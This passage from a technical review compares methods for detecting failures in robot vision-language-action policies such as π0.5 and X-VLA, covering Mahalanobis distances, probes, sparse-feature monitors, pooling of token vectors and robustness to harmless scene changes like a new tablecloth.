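LIBERO-Plus provides far more rollouts, about 2,300 to 2,500 in each of four task groups. The feature distance had an average area of 0.87 on X-VLA and 0.64 on π0.5, compared with 0.96 and 0.75 for action consistency. The X-VLA figures for the distance are less certain than the sample size suggests, because the results on the longest tasks appear inconsistent. With a threshold applied, the distance caught every failure on those tasks with 97% precision, which would imply an area of roughly 0.9 or more, but the reported area is 0.86.

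### Why the distance did worse on π0.5

The policies' architectures may explain this. π0.5's action tokens draw the information needed to produce actions from the backbone at every layer, and the rest stays there. X-VLA's action transformer processes image features, state and actions together through all 24 of its layers. Signs of an unfamiliar scene may therefore be more likely to reach X-VLA's last vectors than π0.5's. Seligmann and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two policies differ in many other ways.

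Different failure rates can't explain the whole gap. The area under the precision-recall curve tends to be higher when failures are more common, which may explain some of X-VLA's lead in Mixer. But the two policies failed about equally often in Drawer, and π0.5 failed more often in Kitchen, which should have raised its area.

The camera views also differed. On the real robot, X-VLA received three views and π0.5 received two, the most its public version supports. In LIBERO-Plus, both policies had a single view and failure detection still worked better with X-VLA, but X-VLA also failed about two to three times as often as π0.5 in most groups of tasks. The cameras could therefore explain the gap in Drawer, and the failure rates could explain some of the gap in LIBERO-Plus.

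Fine-tuning is another possible cause. On the real-robot tasks, π0.5 trained for 30,000 steps with a batch size of 16, and X-VLA trained for 100,000 steps with a batch size of 32, so X-VLA processed nearly seven times as many examples from the same number of demonstrations. Longer training might cluster the features of familiar situations more tightly, which would make unfamiliar ones stand out.

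π0.5's failures also seem to have been harder to detect with other methods. Averaged over the five tasks in the table, the feature distance fell from 0.94 on X-VLA to 0.75 on π0.5. The entropy of sampled action chunks, which uses no internal features, fell by a similar amount, from 0.92 to 0.72. A separate model that only predicts the robot's own motion fell by less, from an average of 0.85 on X-VLA to 0.76 on π0.5 over four of the tasks. Part of the gap may therefore come from the rollouts and the way each policy fails, and not from the architecture of the action head.

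Kitchen is the most extreme case. The robot takes the lid off a pot, moves a carrot from a pan into the pot, puts the lid back and places the pan in the sink. On the same π0.5 rollouts, the feature distance had an area of 0.62 and action consistency had 0.99. The policy computes its actions from the last-layer vectors, so the sequence of those vectors must have contained evidence of failure. The distance missed it because it scores each moment separately and doesn't compare successive predictions. Two learned scores on the same features, random network distillation and logpZO, also treat each moment separately, and their areas were only 0.65 and 0.74. The distance's area also depended heavily on the noise sample, with a 95% interval over three samples that runs from 0.41, which is below chance, to 0.82.

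Comparing a flow-matching policy with one that outputs tokens has similar problems. Rajaprakash and colleagues tested hidden-state probes under changed conditions on π0, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. In simulation, the original probe's area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate was 0.33 on π0 and 0.59 on OpenVLA. On the real robot, it was 0.26 on π0 and 0.55 on π0-FAST. If the probe reads the same place as in *SAFE*, π0's features come from the action expert and the others from the backbone. The lower areas on π0 are still weak evidence against the action head, because they are the ones built from nine thresholds, for which 0.5 is not chance. In simulation, the probe's F1 score also beat that of always raising an alarm by more on π0 (0.71 against 0.53) than on OpenVLA (0.86 against 0.83). The real-robot policies were also trained differently. π0 needed 20 extra demonstrations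 before it succeeded at all, and π0-FAST had none.

### Failures that look familiar

A distance score detects unfamiliar features, so it misses failures in which the policy does something familiar at the wrong time. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a policy that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction. Checking action consistency is also unlikely to catch these failures, because successive action chunks agree.

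Stopping is a particular problem in this setup. Because the policies learned to wait at the home position after a task, the training data contain many moments when the arm is motionless there. A policy that gives up early and goes home produces features much like those of one that has finished. The main difference is in the image, where the carrot is still in the pan, but preserving that difference is of little use to the action head if the next action is to stay still either way.

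When a robot ignores its instruction, its features can still look normal. In Mixer, the instruction tells the robot which of two coloured cups to put into a toy mixer. If the robot picks up the wrong one, its features resemble those from demonstrations with that cup, and the mean and covariance are computed from demonstrations with both cups. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* suggests that this kind of failure can happen. Across three policies, including π0.5, internal features distinguished the prompts with 99.3% accuracy, but an empty prompt did not significantly reduce success, so the instruction had little effect on behaviour. A monitor could in principle check whether the planned action fits the instruction, but measuring distance from the training data does not do this.

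The distance catches some failures in which the robot's movements look calm. Seligmann and colleagues found that it tends to do better than action consistency when a policy repeats the same attempt endlessly or falls back on default movements that don't fit the scene. Action consistency does better when the robot makes fast, jerky movements, as in Blocks and Kitchen. For failures that neither score catches, they suggest adding a vision-language model that judges whether the robot is doing the task, though this would make the checks slower.

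### Backbone and action expert on the same rollouts

Ahmed and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the backbone and the action expert by monitoring both parts of π0.5 during the same rollouts. They used one task from each of four LIBERO groups and moved and rotated the objects until the policy failed in 30% of attempts. Their monitor, MIND, uses features from layers 7, 11 and 15 of both parts, so the comparison does not cover the last layer, which the distance score uses.

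MIND converts each activation vector into a sparse one with a sparse autoencoder. It keeps only directions that reliably match a concept such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". At each step it records whether each direction is active, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 steps, and how often it has switched on or off. A classifier trained on failed and successful rollouts turns these records into a failure score. The "full activations" row in the table gives results for a monitor that uses the original vectors and their running averages. All figures are AUROCs.

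| Features from π0.5 | LIBERO | Real robot, stove task | Real robot, cup task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action expert, sparse | 0.985 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Backbone, sparse | 0.976 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Both, sparse | 0.991 | – | – |
| Full activations | 0.988 (both parts) | 0.74 (backbone) | 0.61 (backbone) |

In LIBERO, the action expert scored 0.009 higher than the backbone. That difference is too small to rank them, since the 95% interval for the full activations alone runs from 0.973 to 0.999 and covers every figure in the column. The backbone was also at a disadvantage because its monitor lacked the records of past activity. On OpenVLA, removing those records lowered the AUROC by 0.08 on one group of tasks and 0.13 on another. A backbone monitor with those records might therefore match or beat the action expert.

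The AUROCs in LIBERO are also close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference between the two parts of the network. Failed rollouts there last longer than successful ones, which probably makes failures easier to detect from either part. The action expert alone caught 84% of failures, and the backbone alone raised false alarms on 1% of successes, but Ahmed and colleagues do not give both rates for each part, so these figures don't show which part detects failures better.

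On the real robot, the backbone scored higher on both tasks. The evidence is weak because the stove task had only 11 failures and 8 successes, the cup task had 14 failures and 8 successes, and the backbone's intervals include chance (0.5). Uninformative features can score below 0.5 in this test, so the action expert's 0.29 does not mean that its features predict the opposite of the outcome. The team tested each attempt with a monitor trained on all the others. Leaving out a failure makes failures slightly rarer in the training data, which lowers the failure score the monitor gives that attempt.

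The best of several backbone monitors scored 0.84 on the stove task. It caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. The team chose the candidate monitors in advance, but picking the highest scorer afterwards makes the result look better than it would on new attempts.

Results from LingBot-VLA, another policy with an action expert, give a reason to prefer the action head. A linear probe on its backbone could recover only 7 of 21 concepts about the robot and the task, so Ahmed and colleagues left the backbone out. In π0.5, probes found every concept in both the backbone and the action expert. One likely reason for the difference is that π0.5 writes the joint readings into the backbone's prompt, while LingBot-VLA's action expert has its own token for the robot's state. Ahmed and colleagues did not test failure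 detection on LingBot-VLA's backbone, so this comparison covers only what the features contain. It suggests that a builder should check where the robot's state enters the network before choosing between the backbone and the action head.

### Sparse features, false alarms and delays

On π0.5, the monitor using sparse features had a false-alarm rate of 3%, against 6% for the monitor using full activations, but this difference is based on few rollouts. The test had 77 failures and 88 successes. The sparse monitor caught about 76 failures and raised about 3 false alarms, while the full one caught about 73 and raised about 5. On OpenVLA, where the features come from layer 20 of the backbone, the two monitors' AUROCs differed by at most 0.02 on all three groups of tasks.

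The results on LingBot-VLA's action expert show that failure detection depends on which part of a rollout is available. The team scored only the first six or eight frames, so that failed rollouts could not score higher just because they were longer. In the bell-pressing task, the arm stopped short of the bell in every failure, and the sparse features had an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.63 for the full activations. The AUROCs fell to 0.58 for the sparse features and 0.60 for the full activations when the task was to lift a pot, where 58 of the 91 failures came after both arms had grasped the pot, later than the scored frames. No choice of features could have fixed this, because the robot had not yet failed in most of those rollouts when the scored frames ended.

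To check that MIND was not just measuring elapsed time, Ahmed and colleagues compared it with a rule that raises an alarm once an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. The table gives the median number of steps from the start of the failure to the alarm.

| Policy and tasks | MIND | Time-limit rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 17 | 49 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 28 | 148 |
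| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 25 | 69 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 10 | 158 |

MIND detected failures much faster in every case, so it must have used more information than elapsed time. With the full activations of π0.5, the median delay was 25 steps. MIND's delay was shortest on π0.5, but the monitor combined features from the backbone and the action expert, so the result doesn't show that the action expert made detection faster.

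The delays also depend on how the team marked the start of a failure. If the robot never reached a stage of the task, the failure could be marked as starting only once 90% of successful attempts had reached that stage. A robot that stalls early may be visibly stuck well before then, so the actual wait can be longer than a measured delay of 10 steps. On OpenVLA, 29–38% of the alarms from the full activations on two groups of tasks came before the marked start, as did 7–21% of those from a combined sparse monitor. These alarms could be real early warnings or reactions to a difficult starting layout, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

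### Confidence in the direction of movement

A monitor can also measure how clearly the action head's features indicate the next movement. OpenVLA assigns probabilities to its action tokens, which can serve as a measure of confidence, although in *SAFE* they detected OpenVLA's failures barely better than chance. A flow-matching policy has no such probabilities, but a probe can predict the direction of the next movement from the features, and the probability of its top prediction then serves as the measure of confidence.

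In a 2026 workshop paper, *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla tested this on π0.5's action expert in LIBERO. For each episode, they summarised the confidence of action-direction probes, the confidence of gripper-state probes, and the pattern of attention to the image. Action-direction confidence predicted failure best. Attention also helped, and the gripper probes were weaker. Probes trained on random direction labels did not work as well, so the signal depends on what the probes learned about movement rather than on a general property of the activations.

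The labels for such a probe come from the robot's own movements, so training it does not require failed rollouts. A builder would still need some failures to check that low confidence goes with failure. Because the summaries cover whole episodes, the finding does not show that confidence drops early enough for the robot to stop. In LIBERO, a summary of a whole episode can also reflect the episode's length.

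A feature that predicts a movement does not necessarily cause it. When Ahmed and colleagues strengthened the feature in π0.5's action expert that best indicated movement along one axis, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%. Causation matters for steering the robot, but an alarm only requires that the feature changes when the policy is about to fail. The backbone probe predicted π0.5's next action accurately, so the same confidence measure might also work in the backbone, before the action expert runs.

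## Combining tokens, denoising steps and layers into one score

Two monitors that use the same layer of the same policy can perform very differently if they combine its many vectors into one score in different ways. Seligmann and colleagues computed the last-layer Mahalanobis distance on X-VLA in two ways. On the Mixer task, using a single mean and covariance for all the action tokens gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.74, not much above the 0.66 of an uninformative score. Using a separate mean and covariance for each token raised the area to 0.98.

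### Ways to reduce the array

At each decision, a flow-matching action head computes a vector for every position in the action chunk, at every denoising step and every layer. For π0.5, that is 9,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. OpenVLA has no denoising steps, so its seven action tokens and 32 layers give 224 vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

A monitor can reduce the vectors before scoring them, by keeping one, averaging several or joining them end to end. Keeping one is the simplest, but which one it keeps affects what it can detect. The last vector in an action chunk belongs to the action furthest in the future. Seligmann and colleagues' π0.5 plans 20 actions and on most tasks executes 10 of them before replanning, so the last vector on those tasks describes an action that the robot doesn't execute as planned.

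A monitor can also score every position separately and combine the scores. Seligmann and colleagues take the maximum, so that one unlikely vector is enough for an alarm. The order of these operations matters. Suppose one of $H$ positions deviates by $\delta$ in a direction where every position normally has variance $\sigma^2$. Scored alone, it gets a squared distance of $\delta^2/\sigma^2$. If the monitor averages the vectors first, the mean moves by only $\delta/H$, and the squared distance becomes

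$$\frac{\delta^2}{H\sigma^2}\ \text{(positions vary independently)}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{\delta^2}{H^2\sigma^2}\ \text{(positions vary together)}$$

With 20 positions, averaging cuts the outlier's squared distance to between 1/20 and 1/400 of its value. When all positions deviate by the same $\delta$, averaging does not hurt detection, and it helps if their normal variation is independent. The maximum is therefore better for detecting a plan that goes wrong in one place, and the mean is better for detecting a scene that shifts every vector a little. Seligmann and colleagues did not test the mean of their distances, so it is unclear how much the maximum contributes to their results.

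Averaging image tokens also discards most of the layout. If an empty gripper changes one patch vector in 256, the average moves by 1/256 of that change. *ProbeAct* (2026) measured how well a probe could recover the positions of objects from a VLA's activations. At every layer, a 4-by-4 grid of image vectors did better than the average of all the image vectors, the average of the instruction tokens, or the last token. Many failures consist of an object being in the wrong place, although recovering positions is not the same as detecting failures.

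Podolinsky and colleagues take a middle course, averaging the tokens separately for each camera and for the instruction. If each camera had 256 tokens and the instruction had 20, a single average over all tokens would give the instruction a weight of only 4%.

A monitor can also learn the weights. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which applies probes to language models, describes attention pooling, in which a trained vector $q$ determines how much each token vector $x_i$ counts:

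$$\bar x=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(q^\top x_i)}{\sum_k\exp(q^\top x_k)}$$

This adds only as many parameters as one vector has entries, but training $q$ to detect failure requires failed rollouts. The same work also describes covariance pooling, which records how the vectors' entries vary together across tokens. For vectors with 1,024 entries, the result has about a million, far too many for a probe trained on a few hundred rollouts unless they are compressed first. The closest evidence from robotics for learned weights is that Liu and colleagues' image-based detector did somewhat better with an attention network than with an average of DINOv2 patches.

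### Separate statistics for each position

Seligmann and colleagues compared shared and separate statistics on all six real-robot tasks. The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve and leaves out the π0.5 figures for Cups, which are unreliable.

| Task | X-VLA: shared | X-VLA: separate | π0.5: shared | π0.5: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Drawer | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
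| Blocks | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Cups | 0.67 | 0.78 | – | – |
| Stack T | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Mixer | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

Separate statistics did better in all eleven comparisons, and the area under the penalized detection time curve also improved in all eleven. Some of the gains on π0.5 are small, and on Kitchen the intervals over noise samples overlap widely. But the average gain is large, from 0.74 to 0.91 on X-VLA and from 0.63 to 0.75 on π0.5.

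The covariance formula explains how shared statistics can hide an outlier. If position $s$ has mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$, and $\mu$ is the average of the means, the shared covariance is

$$\Sigma_{\text{shared}}=\frac1H\sum_{s}\Sigma_s+\frac1H\sum_{s}(\mu_s-\mu)(\mu_s-\mu)^\top$$

The second sum measures how far apart the positions' means are. This spread is unrelated to failure, but it enlarges the covariance and so shrinks every distance along the directions in which the means differ.

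Suppose that in successful data a single feature has mean 0 at position 1 and mean 10 at position 2, with variance 1 at both. The shared mean is then 5 and the shared variance is $1+25=26$. If the feature takes the value 5 at position 1, it is five standard deviations from its mean there, and its squared distance under separate statistics is 25. Under shared statistics the squared distance is 0, because 5 is the shared mean, while the ordinary value of 0 gets $25/26\approx0.96$. Position 2 also scores 0.96 at its ordinary value of 10, so the maximum over the two positions is 0.96 whether the feature at position 1 is 0 or 5.

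Differences between the token positions' means can affect at most $H-1$ directions, which is 29 of the 1,024 for X-VLA's 30 action tokens, while differences in variance can affect all 1,024. For example, if two positions both have mean 0 but have variances of 1 and 99, their shared variance is 50. A value of 7 at the position with variance 1 then has a squared distance of 0.98 using the shared variance, instead of 49 using its own.

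The same linear map turns each position's vector into an action, so the positions don't need to have different statistics. Seligmann and colleagues suggest that they differ because the network works differently depending on how far ahead it has to predict. Their fixed starting noise is probably another cause. At the first denoising step, the ideal output at each position is the average demonstrated action minus that position's noise, so the vectors must contain the noise in some form. Fixed noise therefore adds a constant offset at each position. Subtracting a separate mean for each position removes this offset, which remains if a shared mean is used.

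Computing separate statistics for each position makes sense only if the position means the same thing in every chunk. In X-VLA, the fifth vector in a chunk always belongs to the fifth action. But π0-FAST compresses each chunk into a varying number of tokens, so its fifth token can describe different parts of the movement from one decision to the next.

### Holding the starting noise fixed

If every decision starts from new random noise, a feature $f$ varies for two reasons, the observation $o$ and the noise:

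$$\mathrm{Cov}(f)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb E[f\mid o]\big)+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f\mid o)\big]$$

The second term comes only from the noise, and it makes unusual observations harder to detect, as the spread between positions does. Suppose that in some direction the observation contributes a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 4, and that an unfamiliar scene shifts the feature by 4. Without the noise, the squared distance is 16, which a normally distributed ordinary feature would almost never reach. With the noise, it is $16/5=3.2$, which ordinary features exceed about 7% of the time. Over 50 decisions with independent noise, almost every successful rollout would exceed it at least once.

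Seligmann and colleagues avoid this by using the same fixed noise sample for the demonstrations and the rollouts. They use the first denoising step because any noise sample is equally typical for every scene at that step. At later steps the input already contains part of a plan, so a fixed input would be typical for some scenes but unusual for others.

In a test with random network distillation on π0.5, switching from fixed-noise features to random-noise features from all denoising steps lowered the average area under the precision-recall curve over the six tasks from 0.73 to 0.49. An uninformative score would average 0.43, so most of the signal was lost. The area under the penalized detection time curve, where lower is better, rose from 0.35 to 0.51, and the worst possible value averages 0.57.

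This comparison can't show how much of the loss came from the noise, because it also mixed features from different denoising steps. Those features have different statistics, and mixing them could do as much damage. Most of these figures come from a single noise sample, and Seligmann and colleagues do not report the same test for the Mahalanobis distance.

A fixed sample can also happen to give poor results. On Kitchen with π0.5, the 95% interval over three samples runs from 0.41 to 0.88 for random network distillation and from 0.32 to 1.00 for logpZO. Both intervals are at least as wide as the one for the Mahalanobis distance. Averaging the scores from several fixed samples should reduce this dependence on the sample, but it requires one extra pass through the action expert per sample, and these experiments do not include it.

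Park and colleagues made the opposite choice for π0 and π0.5, using features from the last denoising step, which reflect a nearly finished plan. Their detector had a balanced accuracy of about 0.89 on π0 in LIBERO-10, so features from the last step can work well. But the detector is trained on failed rollouts and can learn to ignore directions that mostly contain noise. A Mahalanobis distance can't do this because it weights every direction only by its variance in the training data.

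### Other scores on the same vectors

How positions are combined also depends on the score. Seligmann and colleagues applied both learned scores to their fixed-noise features. For random network distillation, they used one pair of networks for all positions and averaged the errors over the positions. For logpZO, they trained a flow-matching model on the whole sequence of action tokens so it could learn how the positions vary together. The table gives averages over six tasks for X-VLA and over five, excluding Cups, for π0.5.

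| Score | X-VLA: precision-recall area | X-VLA: detection-time area | π0.5: precision-recall area | π0.5: detection-time area | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, separate statistics | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 70 min |
| Random network distillation | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 153 min |
| logpZO | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 183 min |

The three are nearly equal on average but differ a lot on individual tasks. Random network distillation did as well as the Mahalanobis distance even though it shares its networks across positions and takes a mean. This is probably because a neural network can learn several separate clusters. In the two-position example, it would be trained on values around 0 and 10 but none near 5, so its error at 5 could still be high. A single mean and covariance can only describe one cloud of points that covers the gap.

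Seligmann and colleagues recommend the Mahalanobis distance as a default because it needs no training and is much simpler to implement, and the averages support this choice. All three scores were weak on Kitchen with π0.5, so the results don't suggest that a more flexible model of the same features would solve the difficult cases.

### Choosing the pooling by search

*SAFE* treats pooling as a setting to tune. Gu and colleagues tried three pooling methods for OpenVLA (first, last and mean). For π0-FAST, they tried each method before and after the final normalization, which made six combinations. For π0, they pooled positions and denoising steps separately and tried nine combinations in LIBERO and 16 in the other simulator.

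For each score and policy, they selected the combination with the highest AUROC on held-out rollouts of the seen tasks. They list the options and the winner but not each option's AUROC, so readers can't tell how much the choice mattered. On the real robot, they always used the mean, without searching.

Even a full table of results would have been hard to interpret. In LIBERO, the selection set for π0 had 140 rollouts, about 21 of them failures, so an AUROC near 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.06. Varying the learning rate and another training setting along with the nine pooling combinations gave 135 versions of each probe. The best score among the 135 will overstate that version's true performance, and its pooling method may have come out ahead by chance.

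Normalization also affects how much each vector contributes to the mean. Without it, long vectors dominate. If one of seven vectors has length 10 and the others have length 1, the long one supplies 10/16 of the total length. Normalizing before averaging gives all seven about equal weight.

### Combining layers

For OpenVLA, Park and colleagues by default take a plain average over all 32 layers and the seven action tokens, which did at least as well as the best single layer in their sweep. Averaging also avoids the need to choose a layer, which removes one source of over-optimistic results.

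Because each layer adds an update $u^{(\ell)}$ to the running sum, the average has a simple form:

$$\frac1{32}\sum_{\ell=0}^{31}h^{(\ell)}=h^{(0)}+\sum_{\ell=1}^{31}\frac{32-\ell}{32}\,u^{(\ell)}$$

The update from layer 1 gets almost full weight in the average, the one from layer 16 gets half, and the one from layer 31 gets 1/32. The average therefore contains much the same updates as the last layer but gives more weight to the early ones. This may explain why it performs only about as well as a good late layer.

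Joining layers end to end would let a classifier learn how to weight them. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) tested this with probes that identify why a vision-language model answered a question about an image incorrectly. The eighth layer below the last was usually the best or nearly the best single layer, but combining several late layers worked better than using any one of them. Image tokens worked best for errors in seeing, and tokens at the end of the prompt worked best for errors in factual knowledge. The best tokens for a robot monitor might similarly depend on whether the policy fails to perceive an object or fails to follow an instruction.

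*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses a learned combination of a language model's layers to detect false statements. This method did slightly worse than attention pooling over the last 20 tokens at each layer on data like its training data, but significantly better on other kinds of data. That would be useful for a robot monitor on new tasks, but the result comes from text and may not carry over to failures that develop over hundreds of steps.

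The robot experiments that used several layers are inconclusive about combining them. Grislain and colleagues used a vote among three depths, which can't isolate the effect of depth. Park and colleagues compared single layers only with the plain average, not with joined or learned combinations.

### Memory, delay and dimensions

Saving the full array of 224 action-token vectors from OpenVLA during data collection takes 1.8 megabytes per step at two bytes per number, or about 950 megabytes for a 520-step rollout. Saving one averaged vector per step instead takes about 4 megabytes. However, a builder who discards the array after averaging cannot test another pooling method without rerunning the policy on the recorded images.

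The probes in *SAFE* and from Podolinsky and colleagues compute a score in less than a millisecond per decision, and Park and colleagues' detector takes about one millisecond. Separate Mahalanobis statistics require storing one matrix per position, which takes 84 megabytes for π0.5's 20 tokens and 126 for X-VLA's 30 at four bytes per number. Seligmann and colleagues report smaller increases in memory use, 0.4% and 0.1%, but even the larger amounts are small for models that take up several gigabytes.

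Extra passes through the policy take more time. Gu and colleagues found that sampling ten action chunks instead of one made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. Pooling over time can also delay an alarm. Park and colleagues found that averaging over several steps improved detection, with the best results at four steps for OpenVLA and eight for π0. This adds no delay for π0, which replans every eight steps, but the OpenVLA monitor produces a score only every fourth step.

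The most serious cost is the number of quantities to estimate. A Mahalanobis distance with $d$ dimensions, fitted on $N$ independent observations with a normal distribution, gives a new ordinary observation an average squared distance of roughly

$$d\cdot\frac{N}{N-d}$$

instead of $d$. Suppose the demonstrations contain 25,000 observations. With 1,024 dimensions the excess is about 4%. If the monitor joins 20 action tokens into one vector of 20,480 numbers, the average distance is 5.5 times too large. A calibrated threshold compensates for the average, but not for the errors behind it: the distance gives the most weight to directions whose variance the sample happened to underestimate. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so 25,000 of them contain much less information than 25,000 independent observations.

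When there are fewer observations than dimensions, some directions have no variance in the training data, and the small constant $\lambda$ determines their weight. At Seligmann and colleagues' value of $10^{-6}$, the distance multiplies any squared deviation in those directions by a million, so almost every new scene would look like a failure. Computing separate statistics for each position avoids this problem because each covariance has only 1,024 dimensions, but it ignores how the positions vary together.

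Trained probes also need more parameters as their input grows. Podolinsky and colleagues' probe has 6.6 million parameters, of which 6.3 million connect its 6,144 inputs to an LSTM with 256 units. An LSTM of the same size would need 4.2 million input weights for Park and colleagues' layer average, and 134 million if all 32 layers were concatenated instead. Park and colleagues trained their detector on 210 rollouts.

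## Why features differ, and how to test them on harmless scene changes

A distance score on generic image features can raise an alarm at a new tablecloth because it measures how unusual the features are, whether or not the unusual part matters to the task. There is only weak evidence for the common argument for using the policy's own features, which is that task training discards variation the policy doesn't need, such as the colour of the table. Some evidence suggests the opposite, so a builder has to measure false alarms in changed scenes directly.

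### A new tablecloth in 52 dimensions

An invented example shows how much irrelevant variation can weaken failure detection. Suppose a feature has 52 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on successful data, and only 2 of them matter to the task. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the 52 squared values. It averages 52 and exceeds 69.8 in 5% of ordinary decisions, so a threshold of 69.8 gives a 5% false-alarm rate per decision.

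A new tablecloth shifts 10 of the irrelevant dimensions by 3 standard deviations each. This adds $10\times3^2=90$ to the average squared distance and almost always triggers an alarm. A failed grasp shifts the 2 relevant dimensions by 4 standard deviations each. This adds only $2\times4^2=32$, and the monitor catches the failure about four times in five. If the monitor used only the 2 relevant dimensions, its threshold would be 5.99. The tablecloth would not affect the score, and the monitor would almost always catch the failed grasp.

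| Dimensions in the score | Threshold | Alarms on ordinary decisions | Alarms with the new tablecloth | Alarms on the failed grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 52 | 69.8 | 5% | over 99.9% | 82% |
| The 2 relevant ones | 5.99 | 5% | 5% | over 99.9% |

Over a whole rollout, the extra dimensions hurt detection even more. With 50 independent decisions, keeping false alarms at 5% per rollout requires a threshold of about 89 for all 52 dimensions and 13.8 for the 2 relevant ones. If the failure shows in a single decision, the score on all 52 dimensions catches it about 35% of the time, compared with 98% for the score on 2. The tablecloth is present at every decision, so the 52-dimension score still raises an alarm in practically every rollout.

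A real tablecloth also covers much of the image. If it fills 100 of 256 patches, it moves the average patch vector 100 times as far as a failure that changes one patch by the same amount.

The small score does well only because the example fixes in advance which dimensions matter. If the failure appeared in one of the other 50 dimensions, that score would flag it 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags ordinary decisions. A feature extractor can miss failures in this way when its training discards too much information.

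### What training would have to remove

For a Mahalanobis distance, it isn't enough for the network to respond only weakly to the tablecloth. Suppose that along one direction the tablecloth contributes a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$ to the training data, other sources contribute $s$, and the network multiplies the tablecloth's contribution by $c$. A new tablecloth that lies $3\sigma_b$ from the average then has a distance along that direction of

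$$\frac{3c\,\sigma_b}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma_b^2+s^2}}$$

If nothing else varies along the direction ($s=0$), the distance is 3 for every value of $c$. Even if the network shrinks the tablecloth's effect a hundredfold, the covariance scaling undoes the shrinking, apart from the small stabilising constant. Shrinking helps only if other variation masks the remaining effect. When $c\,\sigma_b$ is a tenth of $s$, the distance falls to 0.3. A nearest-neighbour score with Euclidean distance has no such scaling, so it benefits from any shrinking. The same features can therefore be robust to a new tablecloth under one score but not the other.

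Training also puts little direct pressure on most of the action head's final vector. In the policies that Seligmann and colleagues monitor, a linear map $W$ turns this vector $f$ into a velocity $v$, so the gradient of the training loss $L$ is

$$\nabla_f L = W^\top\,\nabla_v L$$

This gradient lies within the 8 or fewer directions that affect the action, so the loss does not directly penalise information about the tablecloth in the other 1,016 or more. A policy can therefore act correctly on a new tablecloth even when its features change a lot.

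Varied demonstrations can help even with a generic encoder. Suppose that in the 52-dimensional example, demonstrations with several tablecloths triple the standard deviation of the 10 background dimensions. The new tablecloth is then 1 standard deviation away in each and adds 10 to the squared distance instead of 90. The monitor raises an alarm on about a quarter of decisions instead of nearly all of them, and it still catches the failed grasp as often as before.

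### What experiments show about training

A control experiment on the real robot's stove task supports the value of training. Ahmed and colleagues trained linear probes to recover concepts such as the arm's motion and whether the hand holds an object, from both the trained π0.5 and a copy with untrained weights. The table gives the median AUROCs.

| Part of π0.5 | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
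| Action expert | 0.51 | 0.997–0.999 |
| Backbone | 0.87 | 0.998 |

Probes on the untrained copy of the action expert did no better than probes on shuffled labels, so the action expert's information about the task comes from training. Probes on the untrained backbone did well because it still receives the images and joint readings, and a linear probe can recover a lot from a random transformation of them. A high probe score on a backbone therefore doesn't by itself show that the backbone learned the information in training.

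This control shows that training adds task information, but it gives little evidence that training removes background information, such as the tablecloth's appearance. The argument for task-trained features requires both. The probes also recovered concepts rather than failures. And because an untrained copy lacks the pretraining on web images and text, the experiment can't separate the effect of robot data from that of pretraining. A more direct test would train a probe at each extraction point to identify the tablecloth, then check whether accuracy falls towards the action head.

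In *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, Majumdar (2025) ran a similar test in simulation and found that ordinary imitation learning did not remove the table's colour from the policy's features. The demonstrations came in three blocks, each with slightly different colours for the table and bowl. A change detector went through the features in order, computed each one's cosine distance to the nearest other feature so far, and ranked that distance against the earlier ones. The ranks are random if nothing changes, and the detector's score $S_t$ grows when they show a pattern. The score rose sharply when the table changed colour, both on the raw images and on the policy's features.

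The colour stopped triggering the detector only when Majumdar trained the policy to hide it, by adding the detector's winnings to the usual imitation loss $\ell_t$ with a weight $w$:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t+w\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_t$$

This penalty needs demonstrations in which the background varies, because a single tablecloth gives it no background change to remove. The ordinary policy also failed when the colours were very different from those in training, so some alarms on new colours would have been correct.

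In *SEVI* (2026), features trained on the robot's own task also reacted strongly to scene changes. The features came from a safety critic, a network that learns to predict whether the robot's behaviour is safe. In a task with a USB cable, the Mahalanobis distance in these features averaged about 1.2 in familiar rollouts and exceeded 8.5 with distracting objects and different cables. A different cable might make the task harder, so some of these changes may not be harmless.

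Policies may also keep background information because they use it. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) used black or a coarse mosaic to cover everything in the camera image except the robot and the task's objects. The table gives average success rates over four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Policy | Normal image | Mosaic background | Black background |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 87% | 79% | 61% |
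| OpenVLA | 70% | 67% | 40% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 91% | 69% |

All three policies relied on the background, but mostly on its rough layout, which the mosaic preserves. X-VLA was less sensitive on the longest tasks, where its success rate fell from 96% to 89% with either mask, and nearly all of that drop came from one task. Attention patterns also suggest that background information reaches the action. Only 63% of the action tokens' attention to the image in π0.5, and 59% in OpenVLA, goes to the robot and the task's objects.

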